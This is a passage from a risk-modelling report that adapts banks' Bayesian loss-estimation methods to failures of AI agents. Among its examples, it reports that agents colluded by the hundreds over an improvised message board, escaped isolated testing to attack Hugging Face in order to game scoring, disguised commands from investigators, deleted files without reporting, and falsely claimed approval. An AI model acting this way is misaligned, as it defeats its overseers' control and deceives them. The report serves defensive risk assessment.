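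Severity can be updated in a similar way, but the evidence arrives more slowly. In the duplicate-payment example, suppose the experts think their median of $20m could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Given the spread of losses assumed there, this prior carries as much weight as four actual losses. A single $200m loss would raise the median to just over $31m. At one loss in 20 years, the bank would need about 80 years of data for its record to carry as much weight as the experts' opinion. The simplest version of the method also treats the spread of losses as known, so even a very large loss doesn't change the shape of the tail.

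### Adding losses from elsewhere

Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, extended the method to include losses at other banks. Industry data supply the prior, and both the bank's own losses and its experts' opinions then revise it. The model treats an expert's opinion as an imprecise measurement of the bank's true rate, λ. The probability density of λ is then proportional to:

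λ^ν × e^(−ωλ − φ/λ).

The industry data and the experts' answers determine the starting values of ν, ω and φ. At the end of each year, the analyst increases ν by the number of losses and ω by the year's exposure, and changes φ only if the experts revise their answers.

Lambrigger and colleagues tried this on 15 years of simulated losses with a true rate of 0.6 a year. The industry average was 0.5, and by luck the first four years had no losses. Working through their model gives these estimates at the end of the fourth year:

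| Evidence used | Estimated losses per year |
| --- | --- |
| The bank's record only | 0 |
| Record and industry data | 0.32 |
| Record, industry data and an expert who says 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Record, industry data and an expert who says 0.4 | 0.38 |

Even the overly optimistic expert improves the estimate, but this expert was wrong by only a third. An expert on a new kind of agent failure could be wrong by a factor of 100.

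The method also assumes that the experts formed their opinions without using the bank's loss data, but banks usually send their experts the loss history before a workshop. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) notes that if the experts have used the data, the analyst has to model the data and the opinions jointly. Suppose the payment panel has already lowered its estimate from 0.1 to 0.06 because of three clean years. If an analyst then applies the formula to the same three years, the estimate falls again, to 0.5/11, or about 0.045, with no new evidence. Recording the experts' private estimates before they see the data, as in the IDEA protocol, makes this mistake easier to avoid.

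Lambrigger and colleagues also assume that the experts are unbiased and independent, though they acknowledge that real experts are not independent. They suggest that only a regulator, who sees the whole market, might notice a shared bias, but no regulator yet has a comparable view of AI agents.

### Updating when the agent itself changes

A bank's experts can replace the updated distribution whenever a new policy changes the risk. An AI developer may need to do this several times a year. Suppose the payment agent has run for three years without a large loss, giving a shape of 0.5 and a weight of 8 years. The developer then replaces the model, and the panel judges that evidence about the old version should count a quarter as much for the new one. Dividing both numbers by four gives a shape of 0.125 and a weight of 2 years. The mean is still 0.06, but a loss in the following year would now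 raise it to 0.38, compared with 0.17 without the adjustment.

Discounting this way accounts only for the panel knowing less about the new version. If the experts think that version is more dangerous, for example because it is better at hiding what it does, they also have to raise the mean.

If all copies of an agent share a fault, only calendar time counts as exposure. An expert prior worth 5 years of observation should therefore still carry a lot of weight after six months. If the analyst instead counts the running time of each of 10,000 copies separately, that prior becomes irrelevant almost immediately.

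### The incident record for agents

The closest thing to an industry loss database for AI agents is Bouke's audit of 22 incidents that became public between January 2025 and 26 September 2026. Bouke included an event if an agent built on a language model, acting through tools, caused or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator had approved. Each event also needed a primary source, such as a report by the developer, an evaluator or a government body, and not just press coverage.

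Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, happened in deployment. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. In 19 cases, an environment that was meant to be isolated had open access to the internet. The audit is therefore much better evidence about how developers' test environments fail than about how often customers lose money.

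Nobody can turn the 22 incidents into a rate, because there is no public count of the sessions in which they could have happened. The incident reports also omit how many attempts the agents made before one succeeded, and how many the environment blocked. When a second person reviewed the same sources, the two readers agreed on whether the agent's task was feasible in only 55% of cases. They disagreed mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown".

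The count also depends heavily on the definition. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes a much narrower definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires AI systems to be outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. Few if any of the 22 incidents would meet that definition. An analyst could therefore enter 44 events, 22, one or perhaps none into the updating formula, so the panel has to agree on a definition before anyone starts counting.

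### Many agents failing together at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened, based on an investigation for METR.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents working on them began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board on a shared internal service. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined, and they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find information that would help the others. About 700 took part in the attack on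 Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

Counting the attack as 700 failures instead of one would raise the panel's estimate from 0.1 a year to 700.5/8, or about 88 a year, which is absurd. Recording the loss as if a single agent had caused it would also be wrong, because the group did things no agent could have done alone. The analyst should count the attack as one event when updating the failure rate, and use the number of agents involved to revise the estimate of how far a shared failure can spread.

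The case also shows why testing agents one at a time can be misleading. Whether an agent joined the attack depended partly on whether others had already set up the message board. A company that runs 1,000 payment agents through the same software service has to consider how they might affect one another, even if each behaves well alone.

The record of this incident has gaps, even though it is unusually well documented. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their commands, though all the cases the investigators saw were small in scale.

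### Rates from tests

Tests give the number of failures per attempt, which the incident record lacks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

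Very different patterns of cheating can produce the same average. A model would get Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8% of the runs of every scenario. The first pattern would be far more worrying for a company whose work resembles one of those two scenarios. Companies should check the results for the scenarios closest to their own use before relying on the average.

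Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version of its model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent). The old version uses files from outside the sandbox in 36% of scenarios and the new one in 3%. This twelvefold fall would be good evidence that the model's behaviour had changed in that setting, though the rate of harmful acts in real use could have fallen by much more or much less. Comparing the 3% with Gray Swan's 0.8% would be little help in judging which model is safer, because the two tests count different acts under different conditions.

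A low failure rate on one test may not carry over to another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on hacking tasks. Measured rates may also be too low. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own figures on cheating include only the cases its analysis tool detected and may miss some.

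### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

Test designers choose situations that might provoke a failure, so an analyst has to multiply the test rate by how often such situations arise in real use to estimate how often the payment agent will misbehave there. Suppose the agent commits a harmful act in 4% of tempting test scenarios. The invented misalignment chain assumed one harmful act in 10,000 privileged sessions, which would be right if a comparable temptation came up once in 400 sessions. If it came up once in 40, the rate would be ten times higher. The company could estimate how often such temptations come up by checking a sample of its logs for sessions in which the agent met a blocked payment or an impossible task.

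The share of impossible tasks can make an enormous difference. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Suppose the same ratio applied to harmful acts by a company's agents, but only 1% of its tasks were impossible. The average rate would then be:

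(0.78 + 0.22 × 47)/(0.99 + 0.01 × 47) = 7.6

times lower than in the test, even if the agents' behaviour on each kind of task was exactly the same.

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, but it may also behave worse if it thinks the target is fake. In three of the intrusions that Bouke reviews, Google's Gemini stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real. Tests with obviously fake targets would overstate how far such a model would go in real use.

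Records from real use avoid some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of sessions. That is roughly 170 sessions for each behaviour, a far larger sample than the public incident record. Some agents falsely claimed that another agent had approved their work. The total number of sessions is known, but they all come from programming, where an agent's permissions and the consequences of a false claim differ from those in payments.

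Reported incidents are also a selective sample. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Until the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta had not disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Published incidents may therefore rise suddenly because companies have become more open, even if agents fail no more often than before.

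The updating formula can allow for missing reports. If companies report only half of all large losses, three years without a report count as one and a half years without a loss. With the 5-year prior, the estimate falls to 0.5/6.5, or 0.08 a year, instead of 0.06. Somebody still has to judge what share of losses companies report, but writing the assumption down lets others challenge it.

### What near misses can teach

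A near miss is an event that went part of the way to a serious loss and was stopped or did little harm. Near misses are much more common than losses, so they can improve an estimate within months. But each one gives evidence about only part of the chain of events that leads to a loss.

Suppose the company wants to update the invented misalignment chain after its first year, with 100,000 privileged sessions. Staff have caught 20 harmful acts. In a separate exercise, the company planted 50 false records and staff missed six. The experts had agreed in advance how much weight their original estimates should carry:

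| Part of the chain | Original estimate | New evidence | Updated estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful acts per privileged session | 1 in 10,000, worth 20,000 sessions | About 22 acts in 100,000 sessions | 1 in 5,000 |
| Share of acts that staff miss | 5%, worth 20 acts | 6 of 50 planted records missed | 10% |
| Share of missed acts that cost over $10m | 2% | None | 2% |
| Large losses | One in 100 years | | One in 25 years |

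The exercise is essential because the 20 near misses don't show how many acts went unnoticed. With a 10% miss rate, 20 detected acts imply about 22 in total. The updated rate is (2 + 22)/(20,000 + 100,000), or 1 in 5,000.

The estimated frequency of large losses has quadrupled, although the company hasn't had one. But the estimate still depends on the 2% share, which this evidence doesn't test, because planted records cost nothing and staff stopped the real acts early. If the true share is 0.5%, there is a large loss every 100 years, and if it is 8%, there is one every six years. The company can narrow this range by working out how much each near miss would have cost if nobody had stepped in, which still takes judgement but is more concrete than guessing the share outright.

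A company normally repairs the weakness that a near miss exposes, and then has to decide how much the old evidence still counts. Discounting it too heavily is risky because a repair can remove particular weaknesses without changing the agents' tendency to look for new ones, as happened at OpenAI. After agents disrupted the shared internal service in early July, the security team blocked a known route to wider access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had re-established a message board and regained internet access by 8 July, the same day its timeline lists the rebuilding as complete.

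### When to make a new estimate

Updating once a year suits a bank whose business changes slowly. The method of Lambrigger and colleagues adds one year of losses at a time, though in practice a bank's model validators may look at a scenario only every year or two. Updates this infrequent are far too slow for AI agents. An OpenAI agent left the first message on the improvised board on 12 May, and by 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. An annual review on a random date would have had about a one in six chance of falling within those 60 days.

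A company should therefore decide in advance which events require a new estimate:

| Trigger | Example for the payment agent | What the panel should reconsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | The developer replaces the model or gives it much more time to reason | How often the agent attempts harmful acts, and how well it hides them |
| Wider permissions | The approval limit rises from $50,000 to $500,000 | How often the agent has dangerous access, and the size of the loss |
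| Novel incident | Agents at another company cooperate to get around a control | The list of scenarios, and how far a failure could spread |
| Failed assumption | Staff miss far more planted records than expected | Every scenario that relies on those staff |
| Surprising count | Staff catch 18 or more harmful acts in a year, or two or fewer | How often acts happen, and how many staff miss |

The numbers in the last row come from the chain's original prediction that staff would catch 9.5 acts a year. If that prediction were right, a count of 18 or more would have less than a 1% chance, and so would a count of two or fewer. The low count matters as much as the high one because it could mean that staff have stopped noticing the acts.

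The updating formula can change the estimated frequency of a scenario but can't add one that nobody had thought of, so a novel incident requires more than the formula. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra describes assuming before the investigation that a few agents had broken out separately to get the answers to their tasks. In fact, hundreds had worked together, and most were looking for information about the scoring. Cotra concluded that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a complete AI takeover. This is one investigator's personal view, and some readers replied that better isolation might have prevented the attack. Still, an expert who changes their mind about how a failure works should make a new estimate, because adding one event to the old distribution would keep assumptions the expert no longer holds.

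OpenAI had several chances to reconsider before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. These observations contradicted the assumption that the agents were isolated, so the rules in the table would have required a new estimate more than six weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but Axios reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. When the security team responded to the outage in July, its leaders didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents.

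Triggers are useful only if the people who see the evidence know which assumptions it affects. Jackson and colleagues list tracking a model's assumptions as an open problem in AI risk modelling. For the payment agent, a register could list each assumption, the scenarios that depend on it, and who is responsible for checking it. For example, the finance team might check the assumption that the daily review covers every payment, and report any exception to the people who run the panel. Someone outside the product team should decide whether a trigger has occurred, because a new estimate could delay a release.

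A full human panel can take weeks, so the company can't assemble one every time a developer adjusts a model. It could first rerun the affected estimates with simulated experts and call the human panel if the estimated frequency of large losses changes by more than a factor of two. Novel incidents and failed assumptions should go straight to the human panel, because language models are least reliable on cases unlike those in their evidence. The company should also restrict the agent while the panel works, for example by keeping the $50,000 approval limit until the experts have estimated the effect of raising it. A quarterly review would help catch gradual changes that don't trigger an update, such as staff paying less attention to the daily report.
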